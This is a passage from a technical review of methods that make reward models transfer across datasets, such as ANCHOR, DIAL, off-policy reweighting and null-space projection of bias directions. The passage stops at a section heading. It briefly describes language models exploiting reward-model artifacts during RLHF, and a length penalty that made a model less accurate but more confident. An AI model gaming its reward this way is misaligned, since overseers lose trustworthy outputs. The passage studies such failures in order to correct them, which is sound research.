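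The smallest $\lambda$ tried, $10^{-4}$, gave the best accuracy on both the source and the targets. With no penalty, ANCHOR becomes the Naive method, so accuracy must fall again somewhere between $10^{-4}$ and zero, but the best value may be well below $10^{-4}$. A developer can check this for a particular source by also trying $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ and choosing the value with the highest source validation accuracy.

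The best layer to anchor is also less clear than the averages suggest. The middle-layer version anchors the hidden states halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, leaving later layers freer to adapt. Anchoring the last layer gave higher accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, but several of the differences were small, and $\lambda$ had been chosen for the last layer. In image models, however, Mukhoti and colleagues found that preserving only the last layer's features did not prevent forgetting, so they anchored features from several layers. They tested whether a new classifier could still use the features, while Le and colleagues tested the student's own reward head, which takes the last layer's hidden states as input. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each choice of layer would show which is better for reward models.

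### Measuring representation drift

If ANCHOR works by limiting representation drift, students whose hidden states change less should transfer better. Le and colleagues measured drift with two standard methods for comparing representations, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) defines both and explains their weaknesses.

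Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the hidden states that two models compute for the same examples, with one row per example, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA measures whether examples that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating all the hidden states or multiplying them by the same number does not change it.

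CCA looks for a direction in $X$ and a direction in $Y$ along which the examples' values correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search for further directions, each uncorrelated with those already found. One common summary is the average of the squared correlations:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i^2$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the $i$-th correlation and $k$ is the number of columns in the narrower matrix. CCA is 1 whenever an invertible linear map turns one set of hidden states into the other. Subtracting either measure from 1 gives a distance.

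Suppose the hidden states consist of two uncorrelated features with equal variance, and training triples the size of one of them. CKA falls to 0.78, while CCA stays at 1. A linear reward head could still compute the same rewards by dividing one weight by three. A drop in CKA therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has lost information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves an extreme version of this result, in which two networks compute the same function but have a CKA close to zero.

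Both measures also need enough examples. Kornblith and colleagues proved that CCA cannot distinguish representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, more than the 1,830 responses in the HelpSteer3 test set, so using CCA with one hidden state per response would first require reducing the number of dimensions. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the usual estimate of CKA can be too high when examples are few, which would make drift look smaller than it is.

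Le and colleagues compared Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 with the pretrained model. Hidden states drifted mostly in the middle and final layers, and ANCHOR generally reduced this drift. Anchoring at $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ kept hidden states closer to the pretrained model than anchoring at $10^{-4}$ did, but accuracy was lower on all three datasets. Le and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs some drift to learn the task, and that ANCHOR helps by keeping it moderate.

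The confidence-based method is evidence against this explanation, because its hidden states generally drifted more than ANCHOR's but its accuracy was almost the same on both targets (61.0% against 61.2%, and 71.5% against 71.8%). Limiting drift was therefore not necessary for better transfer in this experiment. Unlike ANCHOR, however, the confidence-based student lost accuracy on the source.

The "moderate drift" explanation is also hard to refute, because it fits any result in which an intermediate penalty does best. A stricter test would be to train many students with different penalties and random seeds, then check whether drift predicts target accuracy among students with the same source accuracy.

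### A linear probe of the hidden states

Because drift does not show what information a model has kept, Le and colleagues also used a linear probe. They froze three Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, then trained a new linear classifier on each student's hidden states with HelpSteer3's gold labels. The table gives the probes' accuracy.

| Student | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
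|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 71.1% | 55.1% | 69.3% |
| Confidence-based | 70.2% | 59.0% | 70.1% |
| ANCHOR | 75.2% | 60.0% | 70.3% |

ANCHOR's hidden states gave the best results on every dataset, so its advantage comes at least partly from hidden states that make gold preferences easier to predict, and not only from a better reward head.

The experiments lack a probe of the pretrained model, the baseline Mukhoti and colleagues used to measure forgetting. If the pretrained Llama model scored about 60% on Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR would have preserved information that Naive training damaged. If it scored 55%, ANCHOR would have helped the student learn something new instead of preserving old information. The probe would take little compute because it needs no further training of the language model.

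The probes also miss some of the available information. The Naive student's own reward head ranks 75.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs correctly and the probe 71.1%, even though the head was trained on the teacher's labels and the probe on gold ones. If both take the same hidden state as input, a well-trained linear probe should be able to match the head. Small differences between probes, such as the 0.2 points between ANCHOR and the confidence-based student on UltraFeedback, are therefore uninformative.

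High probe accuracy also does not show that a student has avoided artifacts. A feature such as length can help predict the labels in all three datasets, so encoding it could raise probe accuracy.

### Choosing the best of four responses

The gains carried over to Le and colleagues' best-of-four test on UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows how often each Llama student picked the best response.

| Source | Naive | Confidence-based | ANCHOR |
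|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.2% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 44.2% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 53.6% | 52.8% | 55.5% |

With HelpSteer3 as the source, ANCHOR recovered 3.7 of the 8.4 points that separated the Naive student from one trained on UltraFeedback. With Anthropic Helpful as the source, it recovered only 1.1 of 9.4 points. It also gained 1.9 points when UltraFeedback was both source and target, where there is no domain shift.

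Choosing among four ready-made responses is a weak test of whether a reward model can be exploited, and Le and colleagues did not use ANCHOR for reinforcement learning. A language model trained to maximize the reward could still find and exploit an artifact that barely varies among those four responses. To test this, a developer could train one language model against the Naive student and another against the anchored one, then have people compare their answers at several points during training.

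### Weak labels and the shift between datasets

On average, a strong model trained on the target's gold labels beats the Naive students by 6.37 points on that target and the ANCHOR students by 5.45. The source–target gap accounts for 5.22 points of each, so by this calculation ANCHOR reduces only the remainder, which is due to weak labels.

This calculation cannot prove that ANCHOR only repairs damage from weak labels. The 5.22 points come from models trained without anchoring, so the figure is the same for every method. Any improvement in the students counts as a smaller effect of weak labels, even if better transfer caused it.

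Other results favour that interpretation, however. ANCHOR raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on the source and 0.9 points on the targets, whereas a method that mainly protected features needed elsewhere should help more on the targets. The anchored students also roughly matched the gold-label models from the same source, doing better on 11 combinations and worse on 12, with one tie. We would expect this if the penalty stopped the students from learning the teacher's mistakes but did little else.

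Weak labels are a known cause of overfitting. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models learn their teachers' errors because they can fit whatever labels they get. Better labels can also help when the hidden states can't change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) had weak models label data unlike their own training data. On images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur, ordinary weak-to-strong training produced a student worse than its teacher for 11 of them. The paper's method, RAVEN, combines several teachers and learns which of them to trust. For classification, it trains only a linear layer on a frozen backbone, so its gains over simpler ways of combining teachers came from the labels, not changes in the hidden states.

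Le and colleagues do not report training the strong models on gold labels with ANCHOR's penalty, which would show whether anchoring helps with the shift between datasets or only with weak labels. It would help with the shift if the average gap fell well below 5.22 points, and only with weak labels if the gap stayed there. Developers who train on human preferences need this result more than any of those above, because they have no weak teacher whose mistakes must be filtered out. Human labels also contain errors, so anchoring might still help a little. Adding random errors to the gold labels would show whether the benefit grows with the number of errors.

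Results from outside weak-to-strong training give little reason to expect anchoring to have a large effect. *GRAM* (2025) reports that freezing some parameters raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score by 2.6 points but did not help a 3-billion-parameter model, and that freezing can lower accuracy on the source data. Pukdee and colleagues kept their backbones frozen, so the hidden states could not drift, but still found a clear transfer gap.

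The failed transfer with Qwen may be due to preferences the student learned from the source dataset's labels, which anchoring does not correct. SEAM trained the same student on the same HelpSteer3 prompts and responses with different labels, and it reached 67.6% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful. The student reached 58.4% when trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels and 71.3% when trained on Anthropic Helpful itself, so the new labels closed 9.2 of the 12.9 points between those two models. However, accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 64.2% with the new labels, compared with 79.2% with the gold labels. For this pair of datasets, most of the transfer gap came from the preferences learned from the source's labels.

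## Aligning source and target representations with unlabelled target data

A text-generation loss on source responses and ANCHOR's penalty both work without target data. Many developers have target text, such as users' questions to a chatbot and its answers, but no preferences between those answers. Wu and Choudhury use such text in DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), which trains a reward model's hidden states to have the same distribution on source and target. A reward head trained on the source's preferences should then also work on the target. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) examines the same situation for language models trained on preferences.

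### How DIAL works

DIAL measures the difference between the source and target hidden states with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the source's hidden states must move to match the target's distribution. If the source has points at 0 and 1 and the target has points at 3 and 4, the distance is 3, because moving each source point by 3 produces the target.

Finding the cheapest way to move thousands of high-dimensional vectors is slow, so DIAL uses an equivalent formula:

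$$W_1(S,T) = \sup_{f}\;\big\{\mathbb{E}_{h\sim S}[f(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{h\sim T}[f(h)]\big\}$$

Here $f$ ranges over all functions whose output changes by no more than their input does. In the example, $f(h)=-h$ gives an average of −0.5 on the source and −3.5 on the target, and the difference is again 3. In DIAL, a small neural network called the critic learns to approximate the best $f$. The critic sits beside the reward head and reads the same hidden states. One training step goes as follows:

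1. Run a batch of source pairs and target responses, with their prompts, through the backbone.
2. Keep the backbone fixed and update the critic to increase its average score on the source minus its average score on the target. A penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1, as the formula requires.
3. Keep the critic fixed and update the backbone to reduce that difference.
4. Update the backbone and the reward head with the Bradley–Terry loss on the source pairs.

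Steps 2 and 3 have opposing objectives, like the two networks in other adversarial training methods. Wu and Choudhury ran three critic updates per step and gave the distance a weight of 0.01. They warn that adversarial training can be unstable, and they had to lower the learning rate or add weight decay in some tests. Scoring new responses requires only the backbone and the reward head.

### Results in four settings

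Wu and Choudhury trained Gemma 2B models in the four settings described earlier, where the text-generation loss on source responses mostly did not help. The table compares DIAL with an ordinary reward model, a model that was also trained to predict the unlabelled target text, and a model trained on target labels. The first three rows show average accuracy, and the last shows rank correlation with human scores.

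| Source and target | Ordinary | Target text prediction | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai or Chinese | 62% | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal posts to noisy originals | 67% | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 84% | 73% | 92% | 100% |
| Argument fragments to full essays | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

On translated posts, DIAL did as well as training on target labels. The largest gain was eight points, on legal advice in Korean. On Chinese versions of simple explanations, DIAL scored a point less than the ordinary model, which already matched the one trained on target labels. Training the model to predict the target text used the same unlabelled data but gave no improvement on the posts, so exposure to the target's language alone doesn't explain DIAL's gains there.

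These translations are close to an ideal case for alignment. Wu and Choudhury made the target by machine-translating the source dataset, so both contain the same questions and answers, and the labels are still the votes of Reddit users who read the originals. The noisy and formal posts likewise differ only by a rewrite. Korean readers might prefer different legal advice, if only because Korean law is different, but a test that reuses the original labels cannot detect this.

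In the test with ten labelled examples, DIAL also used 130,000 unlabelled ones from the same dataset, and its accuracy ranged from 85% to 97% depending on which ten had labels. The result suggests that a reward model can learn the natural boundary between safe and unsafe responses from unlabelled text.

Only the essay setting combines two separately labelled datasets, and DIAL helped least there. The text-generation loss on source responses, which uses no essays, reached a rank correlation of 0.562, slightly higher than DIAL's 0.556. The three methods are too close to distinguish with three seeds, and all remain far below the model trained on essay scores. DIAL had a small lead on Pearson correlation, but rank correlation matters more because reward models are mainly used to rank responses.

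For Korean legal advice, Wu and Choudhury also varied the mix of labelled source data and unlabelled target data within a fixed budget. Accuracy was highest with about 60% source data and 40% target data. With more unlabelled data, DIAL matched a model trained on labelled data from both source and target.

### Which artifacts alignment can remove

Wu and Choudhury designed another experiment around an artifact. The reward model receives a list of five foods and must give the highest reward to the one that does not belong. In the source, four of the foods always come from one category, such as desserts. The model can therefore identify every correct answer with the rule "not a dessert", without comparing the foods. In the target, the four similar foods come from another category, such as fruits.

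A model that used only this rule would score about 15% on the target, less than the 20% expected from guessing. In a quarter of the lists the odd item is a dessert, so the rule is always wrong. In the others no item is a dessert, so its accuracy is no better than chance. Ordinary reward models averaged 31.8% over the 20 combinations of categories, so they learned a little more than the rule. DIAL averaged 55.9% and did better in every combination. From fruits to snacks, for example, it raised accuracy from 9.1% to 45.5%.

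The experiment suits DIAL in two ways. Desserts fill most of the source lists and few of the target lists, so the critic can easily detect the feature behind the artifact. The model can also give up the artifact without doing worse on the source data, because the correct rule works equally well there.

The earlier example with a correct answer and a heading shows what can happen otherwise. As before, $q$ is how often annotators in the source choose the response with the heading. Half of all responses have a heading in both datasets, so the critic cannot distinguish the datasets by headings alone, but it can use the fact that headings and correct answers occur together more often in the source. The backbone can remove this difference by dropping either feature, and the source loss determines which one it keeps.

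| | Source loss, core feature only | Source loss, heading only | Feature kept | Target accuracy | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q=0.75$ | 0.500 | 0.562 | Core | 80% | 0.500 |
| $q=0.85$ | 0.500 | 0.423 | Heading | 50% | 1.030 |

At $q=0.75$, alignment reduces the target loss from 0.597 to the best possible value. At $q=0.85$, it makes the reward model ignore whether the answer is correct and rely on the heading, which raises the target loss from 0.740 to 1.030. Both results assume alignment strong enough that the model can keep only one of the two features. With a small weight on the distance, it may keep some of both. But alignment is most dangerous when the artifact predicts the source labels better than quality does, which is also when a developer most needs a remedy.

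### The theorem and its premise

Wu and Choudhury support DIAL with a bound on the target error. Let $f$ be the true reward function, and let $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ be the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong ranking on source and target pairs. If the reward changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in its input, then

$$\epsilon_T \;\le\; \epsilon_S + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

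where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the distributions of source and target prompts with their responses. With a source error of 0.30, $K=2$ and a distance of 0.1, the target error would be at most 0.40. DIAL's two losses correspond to the two terms on the right.

The theorem uses the same $f$ for both domains, so it assumes that the same response would be better whichever dataset a pair came from. This rules out a shift in labelling policy. The bound also needs the assumption that the better response in a source pair corresponds to the better response in a similar target pair. The proof accounts for how much the model's rewards can differ between similar responses, but not for whether $f$ ranks those responses in the same way. For example, if a pair contains one correct and one incorrect calculation, changing one digit in each barely changes the text but can reverse which one is correct.

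The theorem also does not directly apply to DIAL. It uses the distance between distributions of text, which training cannot change, while DIAL reduces the distance between hidden states. Applying the bound to hidden states requires assuming that a single function of the hidden state gives the true reward in both domains, and alignment itself can make this assumption false.

### Matched representations with opposite labels

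Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, demonstrated this problem for classifiers. In their example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2. An input is good if it lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so one rule labels both domains perfectly. The representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, after which both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four of the points show the result:

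| Domain | Input | Label | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | Bad | 0.2 |
| Source | −0.2 | Good | 0.8 |
| Target | 1.2 | Good | 0.2 |
| Target | 1.8 | Bad | 0.8 |

The distance between the domains is now zero, but the good and bad examples have swapped positions. A classifier that is right about a source point is wrong about the target point in the same position, so its source and target error rates always add up to 100%. Training that lowers the source error therefore raises the target error. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a similar risk in their experiment, where a model could align fruits with vegetables and still learn the rule "not a fruit".

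Zhao and colleagues' upper bound on the target error has a third term, the difference between the correct labelling functions of the source and target. When the bound is applied to aligned representations, this term can be large even if the original functions agree. Estimating it requires target labels, so a developer can't detect a bad alignment from the critic's score or source accuracy.

A second problem arises if good responses are more common in one domain. Zhao and colleagues proved that

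$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(d_{\text{labels}} - d_{\text{features}}\big)^2$$

when $d_{\text{labels}} \ge d_{\text{features}}$. Here the errors are ordinary classification error rates, and the two distances (Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 to 1) compare the domains' label frequencies and their representations. Suppose 50% of source responses and 90% of target responses are good. With perfectly matched representations, the bound says that the two error rates add up to at least 7%. A direct count gives a much stronger result. The classifier must call the same share of responses good in both domains, so the errors add up to at least 40%.

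In experiments with digit images, Zhao and colleagues saw target accuracy rise during the first few iterations of adversarial training and then gradually fall, while source accuracy kept rising. The datasets contained the ten digits in different proportions. A developer who used source accuracy to decide when to stop would have trained for too long. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls adversarial alignment fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ.

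Exactly half the responses in every preference dataset are chosen, which avoids part of the problem. But the critic compares single responses, and "chosen" only means better than the alternative. If both responses are good in most target pairs and bad in most source pairs, alignment can still match good target responses with bad source ones.

### When the premise is reasonable for preferences

The premise is most plausible when source and target responses differ in form but not in merit, as with translation, spelling or formatting, and the same people would judge both versions. It is less plausible for separately collected datasets, such as those Le and colleagues used. For example, aligning the hidden states of HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful would apply HelpSteer3's preferences more consistently to Anthropic's prompts, whether or not Anthropic's annotators shared those preferences. Wu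 and Choudhury did not test DIAL on such a pair of general-purpose preference datasets.

A reward model can fail to transfer even when the true reward is the same in both domains. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, relabelled UltraFeedback with a fixed formula that gave one quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. They trained ordinary reward models on subsets in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on pairs where the qualities conflicted. Accuracy was 64.5% after training without a correlation and 59.7% after training with a correlation of 0.6, close to UltraFeedback's actual 0.63. The formula was the same throughout, but the correlated training data contained fewer pairs that showed how to weigh one quality against the other.

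Unlabelled data cannot always fill such a gap. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which the two coordinates have opposite signs in every source point and the same sign in every target point. Keeping either coordinate alone makes the domains identical. If the label depends on the sign of the first coordinate, a classifier using either one can predict the source labels perfectly, but the two classifiers give opposite predictions for every target point. Choosing the correct classifier requires target labels or outside knowledge.

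Labelling a small target sample is therefore a sensible precaution. With 200 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is 3.4 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse to chance but not a four-point gain like DIAL's average on the translations. If the sample shows that the target's annotators want something different, the developer needs a method that learns from their preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proposes a model that infers a new group's reward from a few example preferences in its input, without retraining.

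### Adapting during reinforcement learning

In RLHF, the target data is the language model's own output, which changes throughout training. The annotators' standards stay the same, so it is reasonable to assume that the source and target share a reward. Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL in this setting on XSTest, a set of prompts that a model should either answer or refuse. Some of the prompts only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

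They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 prompts with PPO. After each of the 20 epochs, they sampled one new response per prompt and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to these responses, with the original preference pairs as the source. They measured the true reward as the share of prompts that the language model correctly answered or refused. The true reward rose faster and was higher on held-out prompts with DIAL than with a fixed reward model.

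This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the task has only two kinds of correct behaviour. The runs with DIAL also lowered the learning rate every five epochs, although Wu and Choudhury report that the same schedule did not help the fixed reward model. The method could eventually work less well as the language model improves, because good responses become more common in the target than in the source, and strong alignment would match some of them with bad source responses.

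Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapt the reward model without matching representations. They periodically retrain it on the original pairs but give more weight to responses that the current language model is likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y^+\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

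Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the language model that wrote the pairs and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the current one. If the current model is twice as likely as the starting model to write each response in a pair, that pair counts four times as much. The weighting needs no new responses or labels. Each label stays with the text the annotator judged, so good and bad cannot be swapped as they are in Zhao and colleagues' example.

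Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the weighted loss leads to the best reward model of its kind for the current language model's responses, while ordinary training generally does not. In their experiments on summarisation and chatbot data, the method produced better language models than standard PPO. But the guarantee weakens as the largest possible weight grows, because a few pairs can then dominate training. The method also requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it. A developer moving between two public datasets usually lacks these probabilities, and they do not exist for responses written by people. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model the language model's current hidden states as an additional input.

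### Other adversarial reward models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an adversary to separate what annotators wanted from the prompts they wrote. The two are correlated in HH-RLHF, so a reward model can confuse the type of prompt with the standard of judgement. The researchers used a version of the dataset with added synthetic labels that label every pair by both standards, and varied how often the prompt type matched the standard in training.

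The model computes a shared representation from a frozen language model's output and has one reward head for each standard. A classifier predicts the standard from the shared representation. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the shared layers, so these layers learn to remove the information the classifier uses. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the prompt type and the standard do not match. The ordinary model receives the standard as an extra input.

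| Matching pairs in training | Ordinary | Two heads | Two heads with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary raised accuracy by 2.7 points when a fifth of the training pairs were mismatched, but did not raise it when none were. Increasing the share of mismatched pairs from zero to half had a larger effect, raising the full model's accuracy by 10.2 points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend collecting data in which such features vary independently, since changes to the model have a limited effect. Their method also requires knowing which standard each annotator applied.

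*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which needs neither target data nor information about annotators. CausalRM splits the final hidden state into a "causal" part, which the reward head uses, and a "non-causal" part, which it does not. An adversary with gradient reversal removes information about the preference labels from the non-causal part, and another loss requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original hidden state. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods, better results in RLHF, and less sensitivity to length and flattery. Some of the tests apply reward models trained on HH-RLHF to other datasets, including SHP and PKU-SafeRLHF.

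The training objective can't guarantee that the causal and non-causal parts match their names. An artifact that predicts the source labels is useful to the reward head, and the adversary removes it from the non-causal part. The reconstruction loss then favours keeping it in the causal part. Limiting how much information the causal part can hold may remove weak artifacts, but the source labels provide no way to distinguish a strong artifact from a real preference.

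## Removing a known artifact from the reward model's representation

A developer who has already found an artifact can supply the information that the source labels lack. Several methods use this information to edit a trained reward model without retraining the backbone, and one adds it to the training loss.

### Null-space projection

Fein and colleagues treat an artifact as a direction in the space of hidden states and remove it in three steps:

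1. Collect responses with the feature and responses without it, as alike as possible in every other way.
2. Average the last layer's hidden states at the final token within each group. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1, which gives the direction $p$.
3. For every new response, subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along $p$ before the reward head reads it:

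$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

At $\alpha=1$ this removes the direction completely. To remove several features at once, the developer first makes their directions perpendicular to one another.

For example, say a hidden state has two values, the first for correctness and the second for the number of headings, and the reward head has weights $(2,1)$. If the example responses differ only in headings, the direction to remove is $(0,1)$. If the examples with headings were also correct more often, it might be $(0.6,0.8)$. The table shows the rewards after removing each direction.

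| Response | Hidden state | Original reward | After removing $(0,1)$ | After removing $(0.6,0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no headings | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Correct, with headings | (1, 3) | 5 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Incorrect, no headings | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect, with headings | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | −1.8 |

The original model prefers an incorrect answer with headings to a correct one without them. Removing $(0,1)$ fixes this. Removing $(0.6,0.8)$ reduces the reward for correctness and introduces a penalty for headings, so a correct answer with headings scores lower than an incorrect one without them.

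With a linear head and $\alpha=1$, the projection is the same as changing the head's weights from $w$ to $w-(w^\top p)\,p$, so it adds no computation when the model scores new responses. In the example, the weights become $(2,0)$ or $(0.8,-0.6)$.

Examples that isolate an artifact are hardest to get when the artifact is specific to one source. If one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, the direction that separates the two models' writing also separates chosen from rejected responses. Removing it would discard much of what the reward model learned about quality from that source. To separate the artifact from quality, the developer would need equally good responses from both models.

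### Length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tested five released reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. To measure length bias, they had each model compare two answers to school mathematics problems. One was an incorrect answer of about 184 words, and the other was a correct answer that was either concise (171 words) or verbose (477 words). The table shows how often the models preferred the correct answer.

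| Reward model | Concise: original | Concise: edited | Verbose: original | Verbose: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The four newer models were 7.5 to 25.0 points less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The edit reduced the difference to between 3.0 and 6.4 points. DeBERTa instead favored long answers, and its 83.7% accuracy came almost entirely from that bias. Without the length cue it performs at about chance, because removing an artifact does not enable a model to check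 mathematics.

A bias can differ in size and direction on other data. On RewardBench 2, the newer models' rewards rose with length, and the edit slightly strengthened this trend, raising the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen Institute's model. Longer responses may be better on that benchmark, but a developer should still check an edit's effect on the target data as well as on the examples used to build it.

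Hedging had a larger effect. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 30.6 for the worst. After the edit, the average loss was about zero. The edit left some useful information about confidence, since the edited models still usually preferred the direct version of a correct answer on questions they could answer and mostly preferred the hedged version on questions they got wrong.

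A related test shows that the same method can remove such information. Fein and colleagues labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured how strongly the reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with whether it answered the question correctly. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8B Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for its Llama model. Removing them at half strength left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. A developer should therefore choose $\alpha$ separately for each reward model.

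Position bias was harder to remove. When the researchers moved the correct option among four places in a multiple-choice question, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics was 27.7 points before the edit and 4.3 after. It fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork's 0.6B model and did not fall for Skywork's Llama model.

### Side effects on general accuracy and reward scale

The edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point, and the largest loss for any newer model was 1.9 points. In their statistical test, Fein and colleagues counted an edit as harmless if it lowered accuracy by less than five points. That limit is generous, since Le and colleagues' average source–target gap was only 5.2 points.

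Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the scale of the rewards. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average reward difference between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original language model would then have about four times as much influence unless the developer rescaled the rewards.

In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, the length edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of the gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. On general chat prompts, after a correction for length, the edit improved the selected answers for four of the five models and made them worse for the Allen Institute's model. For this test, the researchers built new directions from long and short responses to other prompts in the same collection, so a developer may also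 need unlabelled responses from the target domain.

### Sycophancy and model style

The same method did not work on sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user regardless of the facts. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise answer, the five models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues removed the direction between agreeing and disagreeing from the representation. On one set of questions, this reduced harmful agreement by Skywork's 8B Qwen model from 36.5% to 16.0%, but also reduced helpful agreement, where the user was right and the model wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the Allen Institute's model on mathematics, helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6% and harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. One direction seems to represent both kinds of agreement, which differ only in whether the user is right.

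A preference for a particular language model's style is closest to a source-specific artifact. To measure it, Fein and colleagues computed how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct most, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. These correlations do not prove a bias, because better answers might happen to resemble that model's.

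Fein and colleagues classify style as resistant to linear removal because it may depend on the prompt and have several sources, but they do not report rewards after removing a style direction. Their evidence comes from linear classifiers trained on the hidden states, which separated styles with an AUROC of 66% to 85%, compared with 84% to 100% for length. Removing one direction reduced the AUROC for style to between 53% and 62%, which means it removed style at least as completely as length. A single direction might therefore remove more of a style preference than the classification suggests. For a developer with a single source, measuring rewards after removing a style direction is the most important experiment still to run.

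### When optimisation moves to another bias

Removing one bias can also lead a language model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork's Llama reward model, using the RLHF algorithm GRPO, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The strongest penalty reduced average response length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

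Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges make answers longer, and that reward models already give higher scores to confident answers. Shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning. The experiment used an explicit penalty rather than a projection, but both methods change how the reward depends on one feature and leave the other biases in place.

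They also proved that no score computed on a fixed test set is enough, in general, to distinguish a successful edit from a harmful one. Their proof uses four cases that have the same test data, reward model and edit, and differ only in the starting language model. Every test score is the same across the four cases, but training improves the true reward in two of them and lowers or fails to improve it in the others. They recommend testing the edited reward model in best-of-n selection or RLHF with at least two different language models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. None of the 30 published bias-removal methods they surveyed came with all the evidence needed.

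### Suppressing sparse-autoencoder features

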